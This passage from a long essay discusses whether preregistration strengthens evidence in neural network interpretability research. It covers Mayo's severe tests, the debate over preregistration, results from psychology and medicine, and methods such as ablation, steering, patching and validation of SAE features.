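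In Worrall's later work, the test is whether a scientist needed the data to construct the hypothesis, regardless of which came first. The fractal that Shai and colleagues calculated from the process behind the training data passes this test easily. Its match with the activations would be good evidence even if someone had noticed the pattern in the activations first and worked out the equations a year later. Advance commitment adds most when a hypothesis contains an arbitrary choice that the theory behind it does not settle, such as a unit's index number.

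### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo puts the emphasis on the procedure that produced a result. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), she defends preregistration as a way to show that a hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Applied to A and B, the argument runs:

1. A result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have turned out differently had the claim been false.
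2. That probability depends on the whole procedure, including how the researcher chose the claim.
3. If no unit has anything to do with planning, A's procedure still finds a score of at least 0.30 about half the time. B's procedure does so about once in 70,000 times.
4. The same score is therefore much better evidence for B's claim than for A's.
5. Readers cannot see the procedure in the result, so they need a record of it.

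Mayo does not object to searching in itself. Searching a DNA database for the source of a sample is harmless, because a person who is not the source will almost certainly not match. The same is true of a scan that finds a strong enough correlation. If unit 17,203 had scored 0.50, the expected number of unrelated units scoring that high would be less than one billionth, even with 50,000 candidates. It would then make little statistical difference whether A or B reported it.

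The claim that the whole procedure matters is the most disputed step. Followers of the likelihood principle hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each hypothesis. Mayo's main example against them is optional stopping. If B tests the unit after every 20 prompts and stops as soon as *p* is below 0.05, the risk of a false positive within 200 prompts is about 19%, not 5%. But the likelihood ratio for the data from any given set of prompts is the same whether or not B planned to stop there.

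Mayo is right that optional stopping invalidates the p-value, but its effect on the likelihood ratio is limited. If B fixes both hypotheses in advance, say a correlation of 0.25 against none, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 in favour of the wrong one is at most 1 in 20, however often B checks the data. This limit no longer holds if B also chooses the unit by its score, because each additional unit is another chance of a high ratio. A Bayesian then has to rely on the prior probability, as in the calculation for A.

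If B draws a unit's number out of a hat, the test is just as severe as a test of a well-chosen unit, but Bayes' rule also takes into account how likely the unit was to carry planning before the test. If only one unit in 50,000 carries planning, about five in six researchers who pick a unit at random and get a score very close to 0.30 will have picked an unrelated one. An implausible hypothesis can therefore pass a severe test and still be improbable. Registering the hypothesis shows that B did not pick the unit for its score, but B still has to give a reason for expecting that unit to matter.

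### The dispute over preregistration

Critics accept much of this but still doubt that preregistration helps. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues reject two arguments for it. One is that it solves statistical problems such as the family-wise error rate, and the other is that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories. They argue that how much a test can reveal depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that a dated plan does not improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead to better theories.

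B's study could easily have this flaw. If the prompts that call for planning are also the ones that request verse, B can register every detail, pass the test and still be wrong about what the unit does. Registration might even make the mistake harder to notice, because readers may take a passed test as support for the whole theory when it supports only the predicted difference between two sets of prompts.

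Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, which takes its title from the first version of the critics' paper. He called preregistration a pragmatic tool against bias. In a perfect world, he wrote, theory would leave the analyst few choices, or "Bayesian robots" would update their beliefs on fully reported data, but in the real world even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. Yet he agreed with almost all of the critics' main arguments. Two of the critics, Donkin and Szollosi, answered in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that by "redundant" they had meant only that preregistration is not diagnostic of good science.

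This leaves little to disagree about in principle. The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a similar middle position in *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking* (2025). He thinks preregistration isn't necessary for good science and doesn't make bad science good, but that it makes bad science harder to do. He also values preregistering studies and simulating data as ways to work out his own hypotheses.

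Mark Rubin makes a more technical objection. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, points out that many defenders of preregistration cite Karl Popper, whose idea of a severe test differs from Mayo's. Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone:

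severity = P(evidence | hypothesis and background) / P(evidence | background)

This formula has no term for a researcher's motives for choosing a hypothesis, so Rubin concludes that a record of when the researcher chose it cannot help anyone evaluate the hypothesis. For the evidence "unit 17,203 scores about 0.30", the formula does give A and B the same value.

However, Popper's background knowledge includes the initial conditions of the test, and a scan of 50,000 units could reasonably count as one of them, since it is more than a private motive. The evidence would then be that the best of 50,000 units scored at least 0.30. The probability of this on background knowledge alone is about one half, so the severity cannot exceed about 2. Even on Popper's measure, then, a reader may need to know about the search, and a dated record is one way to find out.

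Rubin's second objection concerns changes to the plan. Suppose B drops 12 prompts that the model refused to answer, although the plan did not mention refusals. This probably improves the study. But nobody can list the changes B would have made if the data had turned out differently, so the error rate of a procedure that allows such changes is unknown. Rubin concludes that a registered plan open to revision makes a test's severity no more transparent than having no plan would.

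He is right that the exact error rate is lost, but the conclusion is too strong. A reader who has the plan can put the 12 prompts back and recalculate. If the score moves only from 0.30 to 0.29, the change hardly matters. Without the plan, the reader might never learn that B had dropped anything. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (2019), by Brian Nosek and colleagues, makes the modest claim that preregistration reduces *unnoticed* flexibility, and that reports should respect both what researchers planned and what happened.

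### What happened in psychology and medicine

If ordinary papers contain many results that researchers selected after seeing the data, positive results should be rarer when researchers have to commit to a plan in advance. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens tested this in 2021 by comparing ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects the data. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary articles, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

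The gap is too large to come entirely from unreported selection in ordinary articles. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original finding. Half of the 30 that tested new hypotheses had positive results. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas, because they can publish whatever the result. The format also combines advance commitment with early peer review and guaranteed publication, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of commitment.

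Still, the 96% is hard to explain without selection. If *t* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *w* is the power of the studies, the expected share of positive results is

*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

As Choi reports in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Scheel and colleagues calculated that ordinary articles could reach their rate honestly only if more than 90% of the hypotheses were true and the studies had more than 90% power. Other research makes both unlikely. A rate of 44% could arise under less unusual conditions, for example if half the hypotheses were true and the power was 83%.

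In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. The American trial registry opened in 2000, and the later trials had registered their main outcomes in advance.

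Much else changed over those decades. Patients in the later trials already received better standard care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of registration. The later trials do suggest how registration could matter, however. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one, and without a registered main outcome, investigators could have presented that outcome as the purpose of the trial.

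The evidence for preregistration without guaranteed publication is weaker. Choi cites a study by van den Akker and colleagues that found no sign that preregistration prevents selective analysis. Choi also cites other studies in which researchers often departed from their plans. A prominent 2023 paper credited preregistration and similar practices with producing highly replicable findings, but that claim had not been preregistered, and the journal later retracted the paper.

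Unpublished studies are a further problem. Choi cites an estimate that close to half of the plans on one large registry never led to a publication, and that about a quarter remained unpublished because the results were not clearly positive. If 100 researchers each register an unrelated unit, about five will get *p* below 0.05, and those five may be the only ones to publish. Each could truthfully say that the hypothesis came first. A public registry at least lets a reader find the other 95 plans. Choi connects this to Maher's argument, since we need to know a method's failures as well as its successes to judge whether it chooses hypotheses reliably.

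### A prediction that came out backwards

Preregistration is rare in research on neural networks. Two studies from 2026 show what it can do, although neither examines a cognitive function like planning. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested an idea about how meaning shapes the geometry of a language model's activations. Holonomy measures curvature. An arrow carried around a closed loop without being turned comes back pointing the same way on a flat table, but rotated on a globe. Richards measured this rotation, divided by the area of the loop, for small loops in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

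Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions. Richards predicted more holonomy when both directions came from SAE features active on the current text than when one came from an inactive feature. He fixed the analysis, a minimum difference of 25% and the rules for a verdict before inspecting the measurements. The study used 390 text passages, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 25% difference.

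Planes with two active features instead had about 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval: 14% to 36%). A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times.

Without a registered prediction, the author could easily have presented the same data as confirmation that meaningful directions lie in smoother regions of the network. Most readers would have had no way of knowing that the author had expected the opposite. The record prevents this and makes it clear that any explanation of the reversal is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

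The record could not fix a flaw in the comparison. Richards had chosen the pair of active features for their strength, while the control included a feature that the model was not using. The gap could therefore be due to the strength of the features or the number of active ones, and not to their meaning. In a check after the main analysis, distortions in how the method carries the arrow around the loop also accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap. Szollosi and colleagues describe this weakness, and Richards acknowledges it and leaves the cause of the reversal open.

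Registering the plan also did not reveal a problem that Richards could have foreseen. The plan included a measure of how unusual each point was, which required estimating the correlations between 2,304 dimensions from 390 activations. That is too few activations for a stable estimate, whatever the data look like, so he fell back on a cruder measure listed in the plan. Running the analysis on simulated data first, as Gelman recommends, would have exposed the problem.

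### A ledger of 42 predictions

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered a much longer list. They trained small language models and tracked the rule that "she" should follow a girl's name in sentences such as "Sue cried because". In one run on web text, the model applied the rule correctly in 94% of new test sentences by step 925 of training. By step 3,500 it almost always chose "he", although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar argue that the model loses a rule like this when a more common pattern outcompetes it.

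Of the 42 registered predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. The other eight could not be scored because a measurement or an intervention had not met conditions set in advance. Seven groups of predictions also had a falsifier, a result that would count decisively against the group's main claim. Two of the seven falsifiers occurred.

One of these concerns the paper's most striking result. Li and Sreedhar predicted that the rule would disappear if they edited the training text to turn evidence for it into evidence against it, and it did. They also predicted that adding evidence for the rule to the web text would bring it back, but this failed in every run, even when the added evidence was three times as frequent as in a collection of children's stories where the rule survives. They then registered an amendment to test whether the evidence had come too late. Contrary to their prediction, concentrating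 the evidence early in training did not restore the rule either.

In the abstract, the authors describe this as an asymmetry, in which rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore, and add that they registered every confirmatory prediction in advance. Both statements are true, but the ledger shows that they had predicted the opposite, and a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that they had predicted the asymmetry. The failure to restore the rule is still good evidence, because the authors could not choose what counted as failure after seeing the results. Their interpretation, that training settles early which rules survive, is a hypothesis they formed after the results.

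The second falsifier was less damaging. Li and Sreedhar had predicted the sign of a measure of the model's preference for the rule in every run, and one borderline run did not match the prediction. A claim about most runs would have held, but they had registered a claim about every run and reported that it failed.

The five falsifiers that did not occur provide weaker support than one would expect from their number. One belonged to a theory about how much evidence a rule needs to survive. Both of the theory's scored predictions failed, but its falsifier did not occur because it required an almost complete reversal of the expected pattern. Another, for the timing experiment, could not be applied because too few runs gave a valid measurement.

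### When the data already exist

In a medical trial, investigators register the plan before they recruit patients, so the date shows that they could not have seen the results. The date is much weaker evidence for a study of a public language model, because B could run the 200 prompts, pick the highest-scoring unit, register it the next morning and then repeat the run. The network would return exactly the same activations, and the record would show no sign of the first run. Psychologists call registering after the results are known PARKing. They have to pay for and run a study before they can do it, but B could do it in minutes.

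*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines this problem in behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. She produced 2,430 versions of the experiment by varying choices such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could therefore select three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Researchers who study a network's internal activity have at least as much choice, as Mahale's 15,840 analyses of a single circuit show.

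Vaccaro proposes that researchers register a study's history as well as its plan, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. For B, this would mean reporting any earlier scan of the network. This benefits honest researchers because readers can then correct for the search. But readers have to trust the researcher's account, and researchers have so far faced little pressure to provide one. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration, and that workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions.

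Public models make it harder to fake data. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because a researcher who forms the hypothesis after seeing the data had no reason to fake them to fit it. This advantage matters little with a public network, since anyone can rerun the prompts and check the activations. Rerunning the prompts cannot reveal whether B saw the data before forming the hypothesis, so that risk remains.

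A failed prediction, unlike a successful one, is some evidence that the researcher did not secretly run the analysis before registering the prediction. Richards would be unlikely to have registered a prediction in the wrong direction if he had already run the analysis. His public files can show that the plan is older than the saved measurements, but the failed prediction is better evidence that he had not already seen the result.

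Researchers can also register their predictions before the decisive data exist. Li and Sreedhar could do this for most of their predictions because they trained the models themselves. They also set aside three random seeds, trained models from them and left the results unread for a later test. Their predictions about public models lack this protection because anyone could have evaluated those models beforehand.

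B cannot retrain a large language model but can create new inputs. B could register a program that generates the 200 prompts from a random number, and specify that the number will come from a future lottery draw. Even if B secretly scanned the network a hundred times before registering, a unit that scored well on the earlier prompts only by luck would have no advantage on the new ones, because nobody could have known them before the draw.

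## Testing whether the network uses the pattern

Suppose unit 17,203 passes every test so far. B named it in advance, it scored 0.30 on prompts that nobody could have seen beforehand, and the unit in the same position scored lower in each of 100 random networks. The model might still write its lines without using this unit. These tests compare the unit's activations with labels, and the activations depend only on the computation that leads up to the unit. If B set every weight leading out of the unit to zero, nothing later in the network could respond to it, but the unit would still score 0.30.

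A unit can easily be a by-product of this kind. Its activity may rise and fall with that of the units that do the planning because it receives the same inputs, even though later layers give it almost no weight. Researchers have to intervene on the unit to tell whether the network uses it.

### Ablation, steering and patching

An ablation should replace a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt. Suppose B's unit averages 0.95 on the planning prompts and 0.65 on the others. B could set it to zero on every prompt, to its overall average of 0.80, or to its value on some randomly chosen prompt. If the model uses the unit to plan, the start of each line should then fit the ending less well. If readers guessed the rhyme from the rest of the line 55% of the time instead of 65%, that would support the hypothesis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that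 size, B would need about 370 lines written with the unit intact and 370 without it. B should also check the model's unrhymed lines, because losing a unit that matters to all writing would lower the readers' score too.

Steering means raising or lowering the activity, such as by adding a fixed amount to a unit or a multiple of a direction, and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban agent onto the longer route. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the activity, but not that the activity normally varies enough to affect the behaviour. The activity of B's unit differs by only 0.3 between the two sets of prompts, so an effect that appears only when B adds 5 is weak evidence of what the unit does without intervention.

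Patching copies activity from one run of the network into another. It needs a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two ways of doing it. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, to see which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, to see which are necessary for it. The two can give opposite answers about the same unit. Suppose a behaviour depends on two units, P and Q:

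| How the behaviour depends on P and Q | Noising P alone | Denoising P alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Breaks the behaviour | Does not restore it |
| Either one is enough | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

### Backup units and unnatural values

If either P or Q is enough on its own, ablating only one has no effect, so a researcher who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence of this kind of redundancy, in which removing two units together often does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since 50,000 units form 1.25 billion pairs, and it could still miss a function that has more than one backup.

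Ablation can also make a useless unit look important. For example, a unit might stay close to 0.8 whatever the prompt, and so carry no information about it. But training has adjusted the next layer to receive 0.8, so setting the unit to zero may disrupt everything that follows. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation takes a network outside its normal range by construction.

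In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their average output did more damage to image networks than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that units in such networks often output exactly zero, so they may seldom take their average value.

The network itself produced the patched value, but that value may be inconsistent with the rest of the run that receives it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activity. A patched direction can also act through a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed with their three-unit network.

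### Selective units and important units

Long before SAEs, researchers asked whether the units that respond most selectively are the ones a network relies on. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit in several image networks by comparing its average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A selectivity score of 1 means that the unit responds to only one class. The researchers then ablated the units one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to raise the error less.

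Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got the same result for overall accuracy but a different one for single classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Together, those two losses lower the average over 365 classes by only 0.1 points, so a researcher who measured only overall accuracy would have dismissed the unit. Across the layer, removing more selective units caused larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class. B could make the same mistake by measuring only the general quality of the model's writing.

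The results also depend on how selectivity is measured. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on the same units and found that they gave conflicting results, and that the one Morcos and colleagues used gave misleadingly high scores. For example, a unit might have an activation of 1 on 10% of pictures of one class and 1% of all other pictures, and 0 on the rest. Its average activations are 0.1 and 0.01, so its selectivity is 0.82. But it doesn't respond to 90% of the pictures of that class, and with 1,000 equally common classes, about 99% of the pictures that activate it show something else. There is little reason to expect that removing such a unit would do much damage.

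In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with ablation in four image networks. For each class, they sorted the units of every layer into 16 equal groups by how selective and how active they were. They trained a probe on each group, then ablated the group and counted how many places the right answer fell in the network's ranking of classes. The probes did best on selective groups, whether the units favoured the class or responded more to everything else. Most of the damage came from ablating the group that was both selective for the class and highly active. Removing that group from one layer of AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places.

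The method probably explains part of this pattern. A unit that is inactive for bookcases and active for other things is very useful to a probe, but setting it to zero on a picture of a bookcase changes nothing because it is already at zero. Fixing the unit at its average activation would have been a fairer test.

Other studies have found that selective units do matter. Morcos and Leavitt cite a study of language networks by Dalvi and colleagues, in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a similar result for units in image networks that respond to edges at a particular angle. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 26 neurons that responded to classical music and jazz affected an audio model's recognition of musical genres, while silencing randomly chosen neurons did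 not. Jamaa and colleagues, however, found no such difference for their "belief" units. Because the results vary, neither outcome can be assumed for a new unit.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place, because it removes units from a network that was trained with them. Morcos and Leavitt therefore trained new image networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks had much less selectivity but performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units. Similarly, a planning unit could be essential to one model even if another could learn to plan without one.

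### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language network came from an exploratory search. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They then looked through the units that contributed most to a sentiment classifier and noticed one whose value was high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. According to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), a cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), describes the neuron as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

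The two percentages show that the other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has this one. That would also be true if the other units carried the same information, so the percentages do not support that description. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the other units carry this information by removing the neuron. The classifier did nearly as well without it, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons beat one that used only the sentiment neuron.

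Steering gave a more impressive result. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how fixing the neuron at +1 or −1 while the network writes makes the text positive or negative. This is compatible with the ablation result because the two experiments tested different behaviours. The ablation tested a classifier, a separate model that reads the network's units and can use other units when one is missing. Steering tested the text that the network itself writes, character by character, and the neuron clearly can set the tone of that text. Steering doesn't show whether the network depends on the neuron when nobody is fixing its value. One could test this by ablating the neuron and checking whether the reviews the network writes lose a consistent tone.

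Researchers studying sentiment later looked for directions instead of single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports one direction that captures sentiment across many tasks. Intervening on this direction changed the results on both artificial examples and real film reviews.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a similar test. Removing a direction for pleasant or unpleasant emotion lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier in three language models, while removing random directions of matched size did not. But the classifier had been trained on intact activations from the same layer the researchers edited, and the measurement did not involve any later part of the language model. The result therefore shows that the classifier relied on the direction, but does not show whether the language model does.

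### Named features that fail the ablation test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) measured how often the name given to an SAE feature predicts what happens when the feature is removed. The researchers trained autoencoders on layers 4 and 8 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia language model and layers 8 and 16 of the 410-million-parameter model. They used 60% of their text to train the autoencoders, 20% to name the features and 20% to test the names, with no article appearing in more than one part.

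The researchers named each feature after the next token whose frequency increased by the largest ratio when the feature was active, compared with the text overall. They called this ratio enrichment. An enrichment of 50 means that the token comes next 50 times as often when the feature is active as it does in the text overall. Features with an enrichment above 4 passed.

To check that the naming test could reject meaningless features, they tried four kinds in each configuration: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its numbers shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed the test, with enrichments of at most 1.2. The noisy copies were easy to reject because they had lost nearly all the enrichment of the original features, which was at least 137. The paper concedes that such easy targets "test little" of what the threshold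 can do.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each configuration and removed each one's contribution from the model's activations. If a feature helps the model predict its token, removing it should worsen predictions more just before that token than elsewhere. A feature passed if this difference was statistically significant. For comparison, they removed three other features from the same layer, with similar levels of activity but different names, and measured the effect on the original feature's token. Of the 600 features, 191 had tokens that were too rare in the test text and four had no suitable control, which left 405.

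| Configuration | Enriched features supported by ablation | Matched controls supported |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| All four | 0.45 | 0.005 |

Enrichment is therefore informative, because a feature named after a token is far more likely to affect that token specifically than an equally active feature with another name. The control rate of 0.005 somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a control result counted only when a majority of the three controls passed. With one control per feature, the rate is 0.02, about what chance would produce, and the difference hardly changes.

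Enrichment is also not enough to confirm a feature's name. The naming test had rejected all 16 meaningless features, yet ablation did not support 55% of the strongly enriched features. Rejecting meaningless features does not show how many of the accepted names are right.

Some of the 55% may have effects that the ablation test missed. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that they had calculated to influence each token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these. In the larger one, removing such a direction often hurt other predictions more than the intended one, so the researchers could not measure the test's sensitivity there. The test may detect less than 90% of ordinary features, whose effects are probably weaker than those of directions chosen for their influence.

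Steering supported more of the names. When the researchers switched features on where they were normally silent, 65% of the 405 features made their token more likely. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the names. The steering figure has no matched controls, so it is unclear how many other features would have done the same.

### Why activations do not fix the effect of an intervention

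One might hope to predict these results from the recordings alone, by collecting more prompts or using a better statistic. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also from October, prove that this is impossible in general. Their argument is easiest to see with two units that always have the same activation, *x*, on every natural prompt. Here are three rules that the rest of the network might follow:

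| Output | On natural prompts | After raising unit 1 alone by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | *x* | No change |
| Unit 1 | *x* | Rises by 1 |
| 6 × unit 2 − 5 × unit 1 | *x* | Falls by 5 |

All three networks produce the same activations and outputs on every natural prompt, so any correlation, probe or significance test computed from these data must give the same result for all three. Yet the intervention has no effect in one network, a positive effect in another and a negative effect in the third. The intervention makes the two units differ, which never happens in the data.

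The general proof works the same way. If an intervention moves the network in a direction that no combination of differences between the observed activations can reproduce, one can change how the output responds to that direction without changing anything in the data. The intervention's effect could therefore have any size and either sign. B's 200 prompts span at most 199 of the 4,096 dimensions in a layer, so almost any edit to a single unit moves the activations outside the space that the data cover. More prompts help only if natural activity varies in the direction of the edit.

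Researchers with access to the network can predict the effect of an intervention from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every unit, and multiplying it by the planned change gives the predicted effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), a forerunner of this method, compared such predictions with ablations in a small sentiment model. The effect of ablating a filter correlated at 0.19 with the filter's activation and at 0.99 with its activation times the gradient, though the paper describes the second figure as partly an artefact.

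Guo and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They used a statistical test on activations to select SAE features, then ablated the features one at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for linear probes.

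The probes scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because many of the features were never active at the last token of the prompt, the only position the probes read. For those features, the probes predicted no change, which the scoring counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions nearly always predicted a change, but the sign of the prediction still disagreed with the gradient's for 16–54% of the features, depending on the model and the probe.

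The probes also exaggerated the size of effects. For features with the largest probe weights, the weight was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of steering. In one example, the statistical test ranked one feature first for completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", but ablating it moved the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results and present it only as an illustration.

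Gradients describe the effects of small changes. Their predictions were almost perfect for steering steps that typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. When the researchers pushed features by five times their highest natural activation, the prediction was off by more than half of its own size for 39–74% of the features. Even an accurate gradient predicts the effect of only one intervention. If unit 17,203 has a backup, its gradient can be close to zero even though the model uses the unit.

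### Fishing for an effect

Researchers can search through interventions just as they search through units. Suppose A takes the 50 highest-scoring units, ablates or steers each at four strengths, and measures five outcomes, such as the rhyme, the metre and the readers' guesses. That makes 1,000 tests, of which about 50 will be significant at the 0.05 level if none of the units matters. A could then report just one of these significant results, for one unit at one strength on one outcome, as causal proof.

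The network always gives the same output for the same prompt and edit, so the edit's effect on these 200 prompts is certain. This makes it easy to overlook that the effect might not appear on other prompts. With a very large set of prompts, nearly every unit will have a statistically significant effect, because almost any edit changes the output a little. It is therefore more useful to compare the effect with those of same-sized edits to other units than with zero.

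Zhou and colleagues recorded the largest loss in accuracy among 365 classes, with 200 test pictures in each, and choosing the largest loss is itself a search. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 20 pictures per class, with gains and losses equally likely. Accuracy would hardly change in most classes, but the largest loss would typically be about 13 pictures, or 6.5 percentage points. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms are well above this, and they make sense for a unit that detects beds. A 6-point loss in an unrelated class would not be evidence that the unit matters for that class.

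Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most harmed a given class. Removing ten units chosen this way lowered the class's score by more than 40 points, while removing ten random units had almost no effect. Some of that gap arises because the first ten units were selected for their large effects and the random units were not. A fairer estimate would choose the units on half the pictures and measure the loss on the other half. Guo and colleagues used this kind of split to compare ways of selecting features. They selected features by gradient on one part of the prompts and ablated them on another. Features selected by gradient had larger effects than those selected by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task.

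A registered intervention study can still change its methods after the first results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fixed its main comparison on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls. That run supported 46% of enriched features and 7% of controls. The study then changed how it named features, how it removed them and how it calculated the statistical error, among other things. The final figures of 45% and 0.5% lead to the same conclusion, so the changes did not create the result, but they did affect how strong it looks. The 45% leaves out features that were too rare to test, as the original plan required. Counting those features as failures would give 31%.

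Researchers often pick each intervention after seeing the result of the last one. Guo and colleagues suggest that Asiaee's 2026 method for computing confidence intervals that stay valid under such adaptive choices could help. More simply, B could fix the intervention in advance, as precisely as the unit. B would set unit 17,203 to its average on new prompts, count how often readers guess the rhyme, and repeat this with 100 other units of similar activity. If none of the 100 lowers the score as much, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 370 lines per unit, this would take more than 37,000 judgements, so B would probably need a second language model to do the guessing, and would have to check a sample of its guesses against human readers' guesses.

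## Exploring first and confirming afterwards

Researcher B could register a claim about unit 17,203 because an earlier experiment had pointed to that unit. Somebody had to run that experiment without knowing which of the 50,000 units mattered. If researchers tested only hypotheses stated in advance, they would find only what somebody had already thought of, and networks probably contain much more than that.

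### Why some questions have to start with exploration

Training does not force a network to divide up its task as a person would. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, described families of units in an image network. Some, such as curve detectors, would not have surprised a vision scientist. Others responded to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse, smooth patterns on the other, which could help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. This makes sense in hindsight, but it is hard to imagine anyone preregistering it as a hypothesis. Olah and colleagues compared their work to early microscopy. Robert Hooke published drawings of cells in 1665, more than 150 years before biologists developed cell theory in the 1830s.

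Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, likewise treat description as the first step in research, because scientists must establish what a phenomenon is before they can ask how it works. They point out that until the mid-twentieth century, biologists based most of their discoveries on diagrams and classifications. Early questions are also often badly posed. Their example is "How does the pineal gland generate consciousness?", which most neuroscientists would now consider close to nonsense. A researcher could have preregistered a careful test of this question and learned little, whatever the result.

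The historian Friedrich Steinle argues that exploratory experiments have a method of their own. Experimenters systematically vary many conditions, looking for regularities and for the concepts needed to state them. In the 1730s, for example, Charles Dufay thought that electrified objects repel one another. He electrified gold leaf with rubbed glass and held rubbed resin near it, and to his surprise the resin attracted the leaf. After trying many materials, he concluded that there were two kinds of electricity. His first idea would have passed a registered test with some materials and failed with others, and nobody yet had the concepts to predict which.

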